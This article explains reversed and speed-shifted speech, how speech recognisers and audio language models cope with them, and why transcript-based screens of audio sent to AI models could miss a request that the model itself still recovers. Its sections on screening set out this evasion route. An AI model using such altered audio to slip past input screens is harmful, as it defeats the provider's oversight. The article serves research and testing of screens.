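# Reversed and speed-shifted speech and the screening of audio sent to AI models

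## What are reversed and speed-shifted recordings, and why do they matter for screening?

A reversed recording plays from end to beginning. A speed-shifted recording plays faster or slower than the original speech. Anyone with a free sound editor can make either in seconds, and most people do so for ordinary reasons, such as getting through a lecture quickly, catching a mumbled word or adding an odd effect to a song. People can also send these recordings to AI models that accept audio, and the company running a model may want to screen the audio before the model answers. If the screening relies on a written transcript, an altered recording can produce a garbled transcript even though the model can still recover the words. How likely this is depends heavily on the alteration.

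### From a spoken sentence to an answer

Suppose someone speaks a harmless ten-word request into a phone, "Please tell me what time the last train leaves tonight," and it lasts three seconds.

The voice reaches the microphone as rapid changes in air pressure, which the phone measures at fixed intervals. Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook chapter on language processing, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, gives 16,000 measurements a second as a common rate for microphone speech. At that rate, the three-second sentence becomes 48,000 numbers, which form the waveform when plotted against time. Registering a vibration takes at least two measurements per cycle, so the recording can't capture anything above 8,000 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz).

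Some features of speech are visible in the waveform. A vowel's waveform repeats regularly because the vocal folds open and close regularly, and a listener hears the rate of repetition as the pitch of the voice. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, an "ee" repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, or 258 Hz. An "sh" looks like noise. Vowels differ from one another mostly in their formants, which are harder to see in the waveform. Formants are peaks of energy at certain frequencies, and each vowel has its own set because the shape of the mouth determines which frequencies it amplifies and which it damps.

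To find those peaks, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices. Each typically lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, and within so short a slice the sound hardly changes. A standard calculation, the discrete Fourier transform, then splits each slice into its component frequencies:

X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−j2πkn/N)

Here x[n] stands for the N measurements in the slice, the sum runs over all of them, and the size of X[k] gives the strength of the k-th frequency. A spectrogram shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. It places the results for the slices side by side, with time running to the right, frequency running upwards and darker marks for more energy. Speech models commonly take a version with finer detail at low frequencies than at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing.

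A speech recogniser, a model that turns speech into text, then processes the spectrogram. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes one such model, OpenAI's Whisper, which takes a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. For the train question, that is about 300 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network called the encoder processes these columns. Its first filters each span three neighbouring columns, or about 40 milliseconds of sound according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Automatic Speech Recognition*. That is long enough to include the silence inside a "t" or the slide from a consonant into a vowel. Later layers relate distant parts of the recording to one another. For every 20 milliseconds of sound, the encoder outputs a list of numbers, and these lists represent the sounds in their context.

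A second network, the decoder, turns that series into text piece by piece, basing each new piece on both the sound and the text so far. This helps with unclear speech, but it also means that the transcript partly reflects what transcripts usually contain. During development, Radford and colleagues found that Whisper tended to add plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names, because many transcripts in its training data included speaker names. A transcript can therefore read fluently and still be wrong, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to judge a recording.

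In the older arrangement, a language model receives the finished text and answers the question about the train. An audio language model takes the sound directly as input. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a sound encoder, a language model, and a projector between them that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use alongside words. No written version of the question exists unless somebody makes one separately.

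### How to count a recogniser's mistakes

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a recogniser returns the request as "Please tell me at what time the fast train leaves." It has added "at", put "fast" for "last" and dropped "tonight". The request had ten words, so three errors give a word error rate of 30%.

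The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, but the total is still divided by the number of words spoken. If the recogniser had produced thirteen words of unrelated text, the best alignment would have ten wrong words and three extra ones, giving a rate of 130%.

Jurafsky and Martin collect rough word error rates for strong speech recognition systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Newer systems may well do better, but these figures show that even unaltered speech can produce a transcript with about one word in four wrong.

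Word error rate has two weaknesses that matter for screening. It counts harmless differences of style as errors, such as a contraction written out in full. When Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring, the rate fell by up to half on several datasets. It also gives every word equal weight, so a transcript that loses "the" gets the same score as one that loses the only word that would have triggered a filter. A low average error rate is therefore weaker reassurance about a filter than it looks.

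### Four changes to a recording

A *resampling speed change* plays a recording faster or slower, which changes both its duration and its pitch, as when a record turns at the wrong speed. Speeding it up by a factor of s divides the duration by s and multiplies every frequency by s. Sped-up speech sounds squeaky, and slowed-down speech sounds deep and drawn out.

Doubling the speed raises the 258 Hz voice to 516 Hz and doubles the formants too. Jurafsky and Martin put the lowest formant of the vowel in "bit" at about 470 Hz and that of the vowel in "bat" at about 800 Hz. At double speed, the "bit" formant rises to about 940 Hz, well above the normal value for "bat". The formants keep the same ratios to one another, so there is still a pattern to recognise, though at unfamiliar frequencies. Sound that was above 4,000 Hz is lost because it moves above 8,000 Hz, the limit for a file that still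 holds 16,000 measurements a second.

*Time-stretching* changes a recording's duration but not its pitch or formants. Podcast players do it when a listener picks a faster setting. The software works on short stretches of sound and, in effect, removes or repeats cycles of the wave, so a vowel becomes shorter or longer. The result sounds like the same person talking faster or slower, with some smearing or warbling when the change is large. The timing shifts relative to the model's fixed slices, so a silence that filled eight columns of the spectrogram fills only four at double speed. Speech models often tolerate both kinds of speed change, up to a point.

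*Whole reversal* plays the entire recording backwards, so "tonight" comes first and "please" comes last, with each word also reversed. Commenters on Language Log's *Backwards speech sounds weird* (2020), a post about a reversed political speech, compared backwards English to Navajo or Gaelic, and one pointed out that the room's echo arrives before the voice that caused it.

*Local reversal* cuts the recording into short consecutive segments and reverses each one in place. The words keep their order, and only the fine detail inside each segment runs backwards. When the segments are short, the speech sounds rough and garbled, but people can still follow it. *2010, a speech oddity* (Pellegrino, Ferragne and Meunier, 2010) summarises listening experiments in which people recognised half the words with segments of 66 milliseconds in English and 100 in French, and none once the segments passed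 150 to 200 milliseconds.

A whole reversal is a local reversal with a single segment as long as the recording. But local reversal with very short segments leaves each speech sound roughly in its place, while whole reversal moves every sound except those near the middle of the recording. We can therefore infer little about one from results for the other.

Neither reversal destroys any information. Reversing a wholly reversed recording restores the original exactly. Reversing a slice also leaves the strength of each frequency in it unchanged (the sizes of X[k] above stay the same), so the spectrogram of a wholly reversed recording is very nearly a mirror image of the original's. Reversed speech is hard to understand only because the order of the audio has changed.

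### Why backwards speech is not backwards spelling

Whole reversal of a recording is different from spelling its words backward. The word "time" from the train question becomes "emit" when its letters are reversed, but a reversed recording of it sounds nothing like "emit". The final "e" is silent, so the reversed recording starts with the "m". The gliding vowel then runs backward, roughly "ee-ah" instead of "ah-ee", and the recording ends on a damaged "t".

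Reversal damages the "t" because the sound is a sequence of events. The speaker blocks the air completely, creating a moment of silence, then releases it in a small burst. In voiceless stops ("p", "t" and "k"), a puff of breath can follow the burst, and Mannell's *Oral stops* analyses that breath separately. When the recording is reversed, the order becomes breath, burst, silence. The listener hears a hiss that swells, ends in a click and stops abruptly, which is not how any English speaker produces a "t".

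Reversing a recording of a word doesn't produce another word, even when one exists with the same sounds in the opposite order. LMU Munich's *Simple Allophonic Differences* gives the example of "pill" and "lip". Neither recording turns into the other when played backwards, because speakers pronounce both "l" and "p" differently at the start of a word than at the end.

Some speech sounds survive reversal, and others change. Pellegrino and colleagues played 47 reversed nonsense words, built on French sound patterns, to four expert phoneticians and asked them to write down what they heard. All four wrote reversed "mif" as "fim", which is what simply reversing the order of the sounds would give. By the same rule, reversed "sat" should have been "tas", but all four wrote "snas". They heard the "t" as an "s", and the slow fade at the end of the vowel, now a slow swell at its start, as an "n" that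 was not in the original word.

The totals also show that steady sounds survive reversal much better than sudden ones. The phoneticians identified the broad type of sound correctly for 93.3% of voiceless fricatives such as "f" and "s", 88.6% of ordinary vowels, and 9.4% of voiceless stops. Across all 616 sounds, the figure was 66.9%. Sudden sounds are very common in English, and four of the five words in "please tell me what time" contain a voiceless stop. The phoneticians were also trained, and they worked on single short words that they could replay as often as they liked, so a casual listener hearing a whole backwards sentence would surely do worse. Even with a correct list of the backwards sounds, someone or something would still have to put them in forward order and find the words.

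### What a screen is for, and where the worry lies

An *input screen* is any check applied to a recording before the model answers it. It is meant to stop requests that the provider does not want answered, such as a request for help with a crime, and to let the train question through. A *transcript filter* is an input screen that transcribes the recording and then checks only the resulting text. It may use a list of words or a *guard model*, which is a separate model trained to judge whether an input or output breaks a policy.

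The screen judges one version of the message. The model may recover another.

If the request about the train had been harmful and an alteration had turned its transcript into nonsense, a transcript filter would not have flagged it. This is harmless if the model can't understand the recording either, but it's a problem if the model recovers words that are missing from the transcript. Whether the model can do so depends partly on how the provider has connected the screen to the model.

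Worries about messages in altered sound are older than AI. Pop musicians popularised backwards recording in the 1960s, and by the early 1980s Christian campaigners in the United States claimed that rock records carried satanic messages that listeners would absorb unconsciously while hearing only gibberish. Once phones and loudspeakers began to take spoken orders, security researchers started studying commands hidden in sound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work alongside other attacks and defences. Audio language models can now respond to sound without first producing a transcript. Luo and colleagues judge that research on attacking these models is mature and that defences remain underdeveloped, but their judgement concerns the published literature and doesn't measure what any particular company's screening would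 miss. The modern version of the old fear is that a model could extract a message from a recording that screening software processes as gibberish, and engineers can test for this by giving both the same recording.

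## How well do speech models cope with speech that is too fast or too slow?

Most speech models tolerate a small change of speed but make more mistakes as the change grows. In a small test from May 2026, three recognisers made between 15 and 26 errors per hundred words at one and a half times normal speed. One of them made four or five at normal speed. The tolerance comes almost entirely from training, because most recognisers have no component that detects an unusual speed and corrects it.

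### A word at one and a half times normal speed

Write the original recording as x(t), the height of the waveform at time t. A resampling speed change by a factor a produces a new recording:

y(t) = x(at)

With a = 1.5, the new recording reaches after two seconds the sound that the old one reached after three. Its duration is the old duration divided by a, and a vibration that repeated f times a second now repeats af times. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, express the same relationship in terms of frequencies:

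Y(ω) = (1/a) · X(ω/a)

X(ω) and Y(ω) describe the content at frequency ω before and after the change. The content at 300 Hz in the new recording was at 200 Hz in the old one. The factor 1/a scales the content at every frequency equally, so it changes the sound's level but not its pattern across frequencies.

Time-stretching also divides the duration by a, but f stays where it was.

When someone talks at 150 words a minute, an average word lasts 0.4 seconds. A recogniser that takes 100 slices per second of audio has 40 slices for each word. Whisper's encoder then halves the rate, which leaves 20 outputs per word.

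| | Original | Resampled, a = 1.5 | Time-stretched, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 s | 6.7 s | 6.7 s |
| Pitch of the voice | 200 Hz | 300 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Lowest formant of "bit" | 470 Hz | 705 Hz | 470 Hz |
| Words per minute | 150 | 225 | 225 |
| Slices per word | 40 | about 27 | about 27 |
| Whisper encoder outputs per word | 20 | about 13 | about 13 |

The timing suffers equally in both cases. The recogniser's slices still last 25 milliseconds, but in the faster recording each one holds 37.5 milliseconds of the original speech. At the original speed, the small burst at the release of a "t" may have been almost the only sound in its slice, but now the same slice also includes the start of the vowel.

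Resampling also multiplies every frequency by the speed factor a. Ko and colleagues point out that the mel scale, the frequency scale most recognisers use, is roughly logarithmic. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, since log(af) = log a + log f, so speeding speech up moves all the formants up the spectrogram by about the same distance and leaves their pattern mostly intact. For a = 1.5 the shift is seven semitones, the distance from C up to G on a piano. Whisper's first filters move only along the time axis, so its design doesn't make it automatically tolerant of such a shift, and it has to learn that tolerance from examples of high and low voices.

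Speeding up a recording also removes its highest frequencies. At 1.5 times speed, it loses everything above 5,333 Hz, including much of the hiss in an "s". Slowing down removes nothing but leaves the highest bands empty, with no sound above 7,200 Hz at 0.9 times speed. Ko and colleagues trained on recordings with such gaps and saw no harm in practice.

### Where the tolerance comes from

Most speech recognisers don't normalise the speed of a recording before transcribing it. Radford and colleagues describe how software prepares a recording for Whisper by converting it to 16,000 measurements a second, computing the spectrogram and scaling the values to lie between −1 and 1. The conversion doesn't change the speed of the speech, because the software also updates the rate at which the measurements should play, so the duration stays the same. No step estimates how fast the person is talking.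 If Whisper copes with fast speech, it does so because the network has learned that a short "train" and a long one are the same word.

Speech models can learn much of how to handle different speeds from ordinary speech. Some people talk twice as fast as others, and the same person will rush a greeting and then drag out a name. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. For the first release, they relied on the variety of the recordings and made no artificially altered copies. They later trained the largest model for longer and added SpecAugment, a method that warps and masks parts of the training spectrograms. Natural variety has limits, though, since the internet has plenty of hurried talk and high voices but presumably very little speech at three or four times the usual rate.

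Engineers can also add variety to the training data through speed perturbation, which means adding copies of the recordings at slightly different speeds with the same transcripts. Ko and colleagues recommended using three versions of each recording, at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times normal speed, made by plain resampling. On a standard test of telephone conversations, their recogniser's word error rate fell from 20.7% to 19.3%. On three other collections, of Mandarin news broadcasts, recorded talks and audiobooks, errors fell by 2% to 4% of their previous level. There was almost no gain on a fifth collection, of echoing recordings made with distant microphones, where the training data already included copies with artificial echo.

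They also compared resampling with changing tempo or frequency alone. In one set of copies they changed only the tempo, as time-stretching does. In another they changed only the frequencies, imitating a longer or shorter vocal tract. With equal amounts of training, the error rate on telephone speech was 20.3% for tempo alone, 19.9% for frequency alone and 19.7% for resampling, which changes both. The gaps are small, but they suggest that training on shifted formants helps a recogniser more than training on altered timing.

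The technique spread quickly, and *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) called speed perturbation an integral part of the augmentation of speech data. *Improved Regularization Techniques for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) changed tempo and pitch independently, along with volume, alignment and background noise. It reported a relative improvement of more than 20% from all these changes combined, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of speed. PyTorch now offers a ready-made function, *SpeedPerturbation*. Its documented example leaves 60% of recordings unchanged, slows 20% to 0.9 times normal speed and speeds up 20% to 1.1 times.

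Ko and colleagues trained on speed-altered speech but measured the benefit on ordinary recordings. Their figures show that speed perturbation makes a recogniser better in general, but not how well it handles speech at 1.5 times normal speed. The fastest copy in their training data ran at only 1.1 times normal speed.

The architecture helps as well. In Whisper, the decoder writes each piece of text after taking a weighted average of the encoder's outputs:

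c = Σ wₜ · hₜ

In this simplified form of attention, each hₜ is the encoder's output for one moment, the weights wₜ add up to one, and the decoder computes new weights for every piece of text. The formula doesn't fix how many outputs a word fills, so the decoder can spread its weights over 20 outputs for "train" in the original recording and over 13 in the fast one. But attention can't restore detail that the encoder missed because three sounds fell into one slice.

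Context helps resolve some of the remaining unclear sounds, because the decoder also uses the text so far. Radford and colleagues sometimes included the transcript of the preceding audio in training, hoping the decoder would use it to resolve unclear sounds. If a fast recording blurs one word of "what time the last train leaves tonight", few words would fit the rest of the sentence. Context doesn't narrow the options in this way for a name, a number or a word that could equally well be another.

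### How errors grow with the size of the change

The most complete evidence across the whole range of speeds comes from older recognisers and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested whether machines fail on distorted speech at the same points as people. They repeated classic listening experiments, some dating back to the 1950s, with recognisers as the listeners. Their software cut recordings into segments, altered the segments and rejoined them. The alterations included shuffling the sound, masking it with noise, changing its speed and reversing short segments in place. They varied the strength of each alteration in many small steps, plotted the word error rate and compared the shape of the curve with that for human listeners.

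Adolfi and colleagues tested four recognisers (DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Fairseq-S2T and Silero) on audiobook recordings absent from the models' training data. They changed the speed by time-stretching, which preserves pitch, at 40 factors from fourfold compression to fourfold stretching. Errors were lowest at normal speed and highest at the two extremes, and they rose faster with compression than with stretching. Human listeners show a similar pattern. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people could follow speech up to about three or four times faster or slower than normal, with falling accuracy, and compression also affected them sooner than stretching.

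Compression probably hurts recognition more than stretching partly because it leaves the recogniser fewer slices of audio per word. Stretching gives it more slices than it needs, which does limited harm. Three of the four systems learned to spell words by choosing at most one letter for each output and merging repeats. If such a system produces 50 outputs a second, an average word spoken at 150 words a minute gets 20 of them, but only five at fourfold compression. A six-letter word then cannot be spelled in full, even if the network has registered the sound clearly.

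Speech recognisers can have performance curves similar to people's and still process speech differently. People can understand much of a heavily compressed sentence if the experimenter inserts short silences to restore the time that compression removed. Adolfi and colleagues tried this on the recognisers across a wide range of settings, and none improved. Their errors rose as the silences grew longer. How easily a person can follow a recording is therefore a poor guide to whether software will transcribe it.

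The four systems got only about 80% of words right even on unaltered recordings, far below what current recognisers manage on audiobooks, so their exact error rates have little bearing on a modern product. The U shape seems more reliable, because it appeared in four different designs and in another study. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajendran and Zou, 2022) tested wav2vec 2.0 and a related model, HuBERT, using resampling instead of time-stretching, and also found that errors rose in both directions from normal speed. HuBERT made fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 under the artificial disturbances tested, but took about 25% longer to run.

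Recognition errors are not always lowest at a recording's original speed. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes a player that varies its speed during a recording. On audiobooks it ran 1.30 times faster than normal on average, and a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors on its output than on speech sped up uniformly by the same amount. On English read aloud by Japanese speakers, where the average was 1.29, the recogniser did better on the faster version than on the original. Learners often read slowly, so the faster version may have been closer to the fluent speech on which recognisers train. The player had an advantage in these tests because it used the same recogniser to choose its speeds. Still, the results suggest that whether speech is too fast depends on the speaker as well as the speed setting. A 1.5-times increase that makes a slow reader sound brisk would push an already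 brisk reader well outside the usual range.

### Newer recognisers at 1.5 times speed

The best direct evidence on more recent systems is narrow. For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded 3.9 hours of three people summarising and discussing research papers on language processing. One speaker had an Australian accent, one an Indian accent and one a northern Chinese accent. They transcribed the recordings at normal speed and at 1.5 times speed with three systems: OpenAI's paid Whisper API; CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that writes down every "um" and false start; and Phi-4, a Microsoft language model that accepts audio. The table gives word error rates at normal speed and then at 1.5 times speed.

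| | Australian speaker | Indian speaker | Northern Chinese speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | 18.2% → 26.0% | 9.6% → 14.8% | 15.0% → 20.8% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% → 20.8% | 9.0% → 16.2% | 8.6% → 23.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 25.6% | 4.1% → 17.1% | 4.4% → 22.2% |

When the recordings were sped up, every system made more errors for every speaker, and the systems that had been most accurate worsened the most. CrisperWhisper's errors rose four- or fivefold, while Whisper's rose by roughly a half. On the Australian recordings, the three systems' error rates were far apart at normal speed but within about five points of one another at 1.5 times speed. Jin and colleagues describe CrisperWhisper as the most accurate of the three overall, but in their results for fast speech it didn't have the lowest error rate for any of these speakers.

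Jin and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output by hand, which favours CrisperWhisper at normal speed. A second person independently corrected ten transcripts and differed on only 2.77% of words, so the references are probably sound. However, they keep the hesitations that ordinary Whisper tends to leave out. Some of Whisper's 18% error rate is probably due to this difference in style or to unfamiliar vocabulary. When Jin and colleagues gave Whisper's large model extra training on their own recordings, its error rate fell from 15.4% to 4.9%. The rise within each row of the table is therefore more informative than the comparison between rows, though it is based on only one voice per accent.

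Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the three systems has learned to represent speech independently of its tempo, and they recommend more training on altered speeds. That fits what is known of the training, since copies at 0.9 and 1.1 times normal speed would cover the middle of the range, and 1.5 is well outside it. They don't say whether they preserved pitch when they sped up the speech, so their figures can't separate the effect of shorter words from that of shifted formants.

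Jin and colleagues also found that errors in these recordings fell unevenly across the vocabulary. At normal speed and after the extra training, the smallest Whisper model got specialist terms wrong in 35 of 117 appearances (30%) and common grammatical words in 62 of 966 (6%). They did not test whether changing the speed adds errors in the same proportions. If it does, the model will get unusual words wrong at a higher rate than common ones, and filters often depend on those unusual words.

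### Does slowing a recording down help?

Slower speech gives a recogniser more slices per word, so it might help with words that are hard to tell apart. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this on Whisper in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, as part of research into making synthetic speech clearer for non-native listeners. They had a speech synthesiser read sentences built around pairs such as "peel" and "pill" or "fool" and "full". In "I saw full written on the note pad", either word of the pair would fit, so the decoder can't use context to choose between them as it usually does.

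When the synthesiser slowed the whole sentence, Whisper's error rate fell from 21.4% to 16.4% on the target words and from 17.1% to 16.0% over complete sentences. The synthesiser kept each sound at its natural pitch, so this is closer to time-stretching than to playing a record slowly.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of slowing speech. The slow version used 1.2 times the synthesiser's standard durations, but the faster version used 0.75 times, making it a third quicker than standard. Whisper did better on slow speech than on brisk speech, which doesn't show whether slowing an ordinary recording would help. The improvement was statistically significant only for sentences with one target word, and only just (p = 0.043).

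Slowing also changed the kind of mistake. At the faster speed, 28.6% of Whisper's errors on target words were words from outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel", compared with 68.4% in the slowed version. Given the overall error rates, confusions within a pair fell from about 15% of target words to about 5%, while other wrong words rose from about 6% to about 11%. Slowing evidently made the vowel easier to identify and something else harder. An engineer who slows suspicious recordings before transcribing them can expect to correct some errors and introduce a smaller number of new ones.

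French-speaking listeners who took the same kind of test reacted differently from Whisper. In sentences with one target word, slowing the whole sentence raised their error rate on words with the shorter vowel, such as "pill", from 16.9% to 29.7%. They also rated some of the slowed versions that misled them as easier to understand. Tuttösí and colleagues conclude that Whisper does not use duration as human listeners do.

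### Audio language models and the newest recognisers

Phi-4, a language model with audio input, lost accuracy on fast speech when it had to transcribe every word. Most tests of audio language models don't require a full transcript. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests models in 110 languages and dialects by playing a passage and asking a multiple-choice question about it. A model can miss several words and still pick the right answer from four options, so a model that scores well on such a test may still transcribe quite poorly.

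*VCB Bench* (2025) varied the speaker's accent, age and speed, among other things, and measured how far each model's score fell. Of the speaker variations, changed speed and elderly voices caused the largest drops, and the weaker models' scores fell the most. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, scored no lower when the speed changed.

Jin and colleagues also tested their three systems with added noise, and the speed change did more damage than the noise in 13 of 15 comparisons. That ranking depends on how much of each the researchers applied, since a lot of noise does more damage than even a large speed change. Models differed widely across the tests. One audio language model may lose nothing at a speed at which another loses a sizeable part of its score, and a model's accuracy on ordinary speech does not predict how well it will cope.

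*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven speech recognisers, including new commercial systems such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe. Its recordings include whispering, a running fan, distant microphones and mixtures of two languages, but no speech that has been sped up or slowed down. Systems with similar scores on ordinary speech may respond differently to changes in speed, as two of them did to whispering. Zoom's recogniser and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on English recorded in quiet conditions, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's was 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's system left words out.

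Many products put a voice activity detector, a small model that decides which parts of a recording contain speech, in front of the recogniser. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind one that discarded apparent silence, its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. They didn't try this with altered speeds. Someone who wants to know how a screen will treat fast speech has to test the whole chain of software, including the detector, rather than the recogniser alone.

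## What can a speech model recover from speech played backwards?

How much a speech model can recover depends on the length of the segments reversed. If software cuts a recording into segments of about 20 milliseconds and reverses each one in place, recognisers trained only on ordinary speech still get most of the words. If it reverses the whole recording in one piece, some models can still tell who is speaking, but the little published evidence suggests that they recover almost none of the words. Models can recover the words if another program first restores the recording to its original direction, which takes a fraction of a second.

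### One slice, backwards

Most recognisers work only from the strengths in a spectrogram, and reversing a slice leaves these unchanged. To see why, take a slice x[n] of N measurements and write it in the opposite order:

r[n] = x[N − 1 − n]

Putting r[n] into the discrete Fourier transform and renumbering the terms gives

R[k] = e^(j2πk/N) · X*[k]

X*[k] is the complex conjugate of X[k], which has the same size and the opposite phase. (The phase of a vibration is the point in its cycle at which it starts.) The factor in front has size one, so it also changes only the phase. The strengths |R[k]| and |X[k]| are therefore equal at every frequency.

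A slice of four measurements is enough to check this. For 1, 2, 0, −1, the transform gives 2, 1 − 3j, 0 and 1 + 3j. For the reversed slice, −1, 0, 2, 1, it gives 2, −3 + j, 0 and −3 − j. The second and fourth values differ, but their size is still √10, so the two slices would look identical in a spectrogram.

A few recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, take the waveform directly, including its phase, so any tolerance they have for a reversed slice must come from training.

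The proof applies to a slice that the software reverses as a unit. Local reversal often splits a slice between segments, because the segments don't line up with the recogniser's slices. With 50-millisecond segments, about half the slices fall inside a single segment, and their columns of the spectrogram just move. With 5-millisecond segments, every slice covers at least five segments, each reversed separately. The strengths of the frequencies within each segment survive, but 5 milliseconds of sound can only separate frequencies at least about 200 Hz apart (one divided by 0.005 seconds). That preserves the rough shape of a vowel's formants but not the pitch of a low voice.

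### How far each sound moves

Local reversal moves a sound by at most the length of one segment, while whole reversal can move it by up to the length of the recording. The table shows the difference for the three-second question about the last train, using a spectrogram with one column every 10 milliseconds.

| | Local reversal, 20 ms segments | Local reversal, 100 ms segments | Whole reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
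| Furthest that a sound moves | 20 ms | 100 ms | 3 s |
| The same distance in columns | 2 | 10 | 300 |
| Order of the words | kept | kept | reversed |
| Order of events inside a "t" | mostly kept | often reversed | reversed |

An average word fills about 40 columns, so a shift of two columns barely changes it. A shift of ten can put the burst of a "t" before the silence that should precede it, or swap a short vowel with the consonant next to it.

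### Local reversal: what people and recognisers can follow

*Data Augmentation with Locally-Time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Ng and Lee, 2021) cites a study by Ueda and colleagues in which human listeners heard speech in several languages, cut into short segments that were each reversed. Intelligibility stayed above 90% when the segments were shorter than 50 milliseconds and fell below 25% when they were longer than 100. This fits the experiments that Pellegrino and colleagues summarised.

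Adolfi and colleagues included local reversal in their tests of four older recognisers. Across 58 segment lengths, from an eighth of a millisecond to 1.2 seconds, the recognisers' error curve closely matched that of human listeners. Their tolerance of reversal was a by-product of learning only to transcribe ordinary speech.

Another alteration in the same paper helps to explain this tolerance. The software randomly shuffled the measurements within each segment, which, unlike reversal, changes the strength of each frequency. The models could no longer recognise the speech when the segments were only about 2 milliseconds long. Recognisers evidently depend much more on those strengths than on the order of the measurements.

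The other manipulation divided the sound into tiles of time and frequency and averaged the detail within each tile, much like pixelating a photograph. The recognisers did better on this blurred speech than on locally reversed speech at the same time scale, as people do. Missing detail seems to hinder recognition less than detail in the wrong order.

Adolfi and colleagues give two possible explanations for the matching curves. People and recognisers might process speech in the same way, or speech might carry its information at certain time scales, in which case any competent listener would fail once reversal scrambled the signal at those scales. The second explanation is enough to explain the reversal result, and it gives some reason to expect a similar curve from newer recognisers, though perhaps with fewer errors overall.

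Ng and Lee looked more closely at segments between 5 and 50 milliseconds. They trained a separate recogniser on each of four collections of ordinary speech: two of English read aloud (TIMIT and WSJ), one of Mandarin read aloud (Aishell) and one of public talks in English (Ted-lium2). Then they tested each recogniser on locally reversed recordings. In all four cases, errors jumped at 5 milliseconds, fell as the segments grew towards 20, and rose steadily from there to 50. The best results came between 15 and 30 milliseconds. They cite an earlier study of English and Japanese that found a substantial loss of accuracy beyond 50 milliseconds.

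The shortest segments did more harm than slightly longer ones, and Ng and Lee suggest two causes. Segments of 5 milliseconds create 200 joins a second, and the waveform can jump at each join, which adds noise. The reversal also disturbs the pitch and formants.

The Mandarin results favour the second cause. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, and with segments of 10 milliseconds or less, the recogniser more often confused syllables that differ in a single feature, such as *shì* (city) and *shí* (time), which differ only in tone. Adolfi and colleagues also smoothed the joins in their own recordings and found that the jumps had no effect on the results. Noise from the joins is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

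Other errors were smaller. The English recognisers more often confused similar consonants, writing "n" for "m" or "l" for "w", and dropped small words such as "a" and "the". In Mandarin, longer segments led to more missing characters. A missing "the" usually doesn't affect a filter, but one wrong consonant in an important word may make it miss a match.

Ng and Lee also added locally reversed copies to the training data, much as Ko and colleagues had done with speed-altered copies. The table gives error rates on ordinary speech before and after this change. Errors are measured in individual speech sounds for TIMIT, Chinese characters for Aishell, and words for the other two.

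| | Ordinary speech only | With locally reversed copies (25 and 30 ms) | With speed-altered copies (0.9 and 1.1 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| WSJ | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Aishell | 7.4% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Ted-lium2 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.7% |

The reversed copies helped on every collection, but speed-altered copies helped a little more. Both methods tripled the training data, so part of the gain may come from more training. The reversed copies helped most on WSJ when the recogniser had no separate language model to correct its wording, cutting the error rate from 14.5% to 10.5%. Longer segments could do harm, as on TIMIT, where copies with segments of 45 and 50 milliseconds raised the error rate to 19.1%.

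Ng and Lee tested the retrained recognisers only on ordinary recordings, so these figures don't show how well the recognisers transcribe locally reversed speech. Training on such speech very probably helps a recogniser transcribe it, but someone would have to measure by how much.

### Whole reversal keeps the voice

Because whole reversal only mirrors the spectrogram in time, any average over its columns stays the same:

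(1/T) · Σ S(t, f) = (1/T) · Σ S(T + 1 − t, f)

S(t, f) is the strength of frequency f in column t, T is the number of columns, and both sums run over all T columns. Much of what makes a voice recognisable, including its usual pitch and the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth, affects these averages. A reversed recording should therefore sound like the same person.

*Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) tested whether this holds for speech models. Elbanna ran recordings of many speakers, along with a reversed copy of each recording, through a range of models. Elbanna then trained a simple classifier to identify the speaker from each model's output, using only the forward recordings, and tested it on both the forward and reversed ones.

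The classifier was equally accurate on forward and reversed speech when it worked from plain spectrograms. It also lost no significant accuracy on reversed speech with the BYOL models, which had done well at identifying voices in Elbanna's other experiments. But it did clearly worse on reversed speech with wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec.

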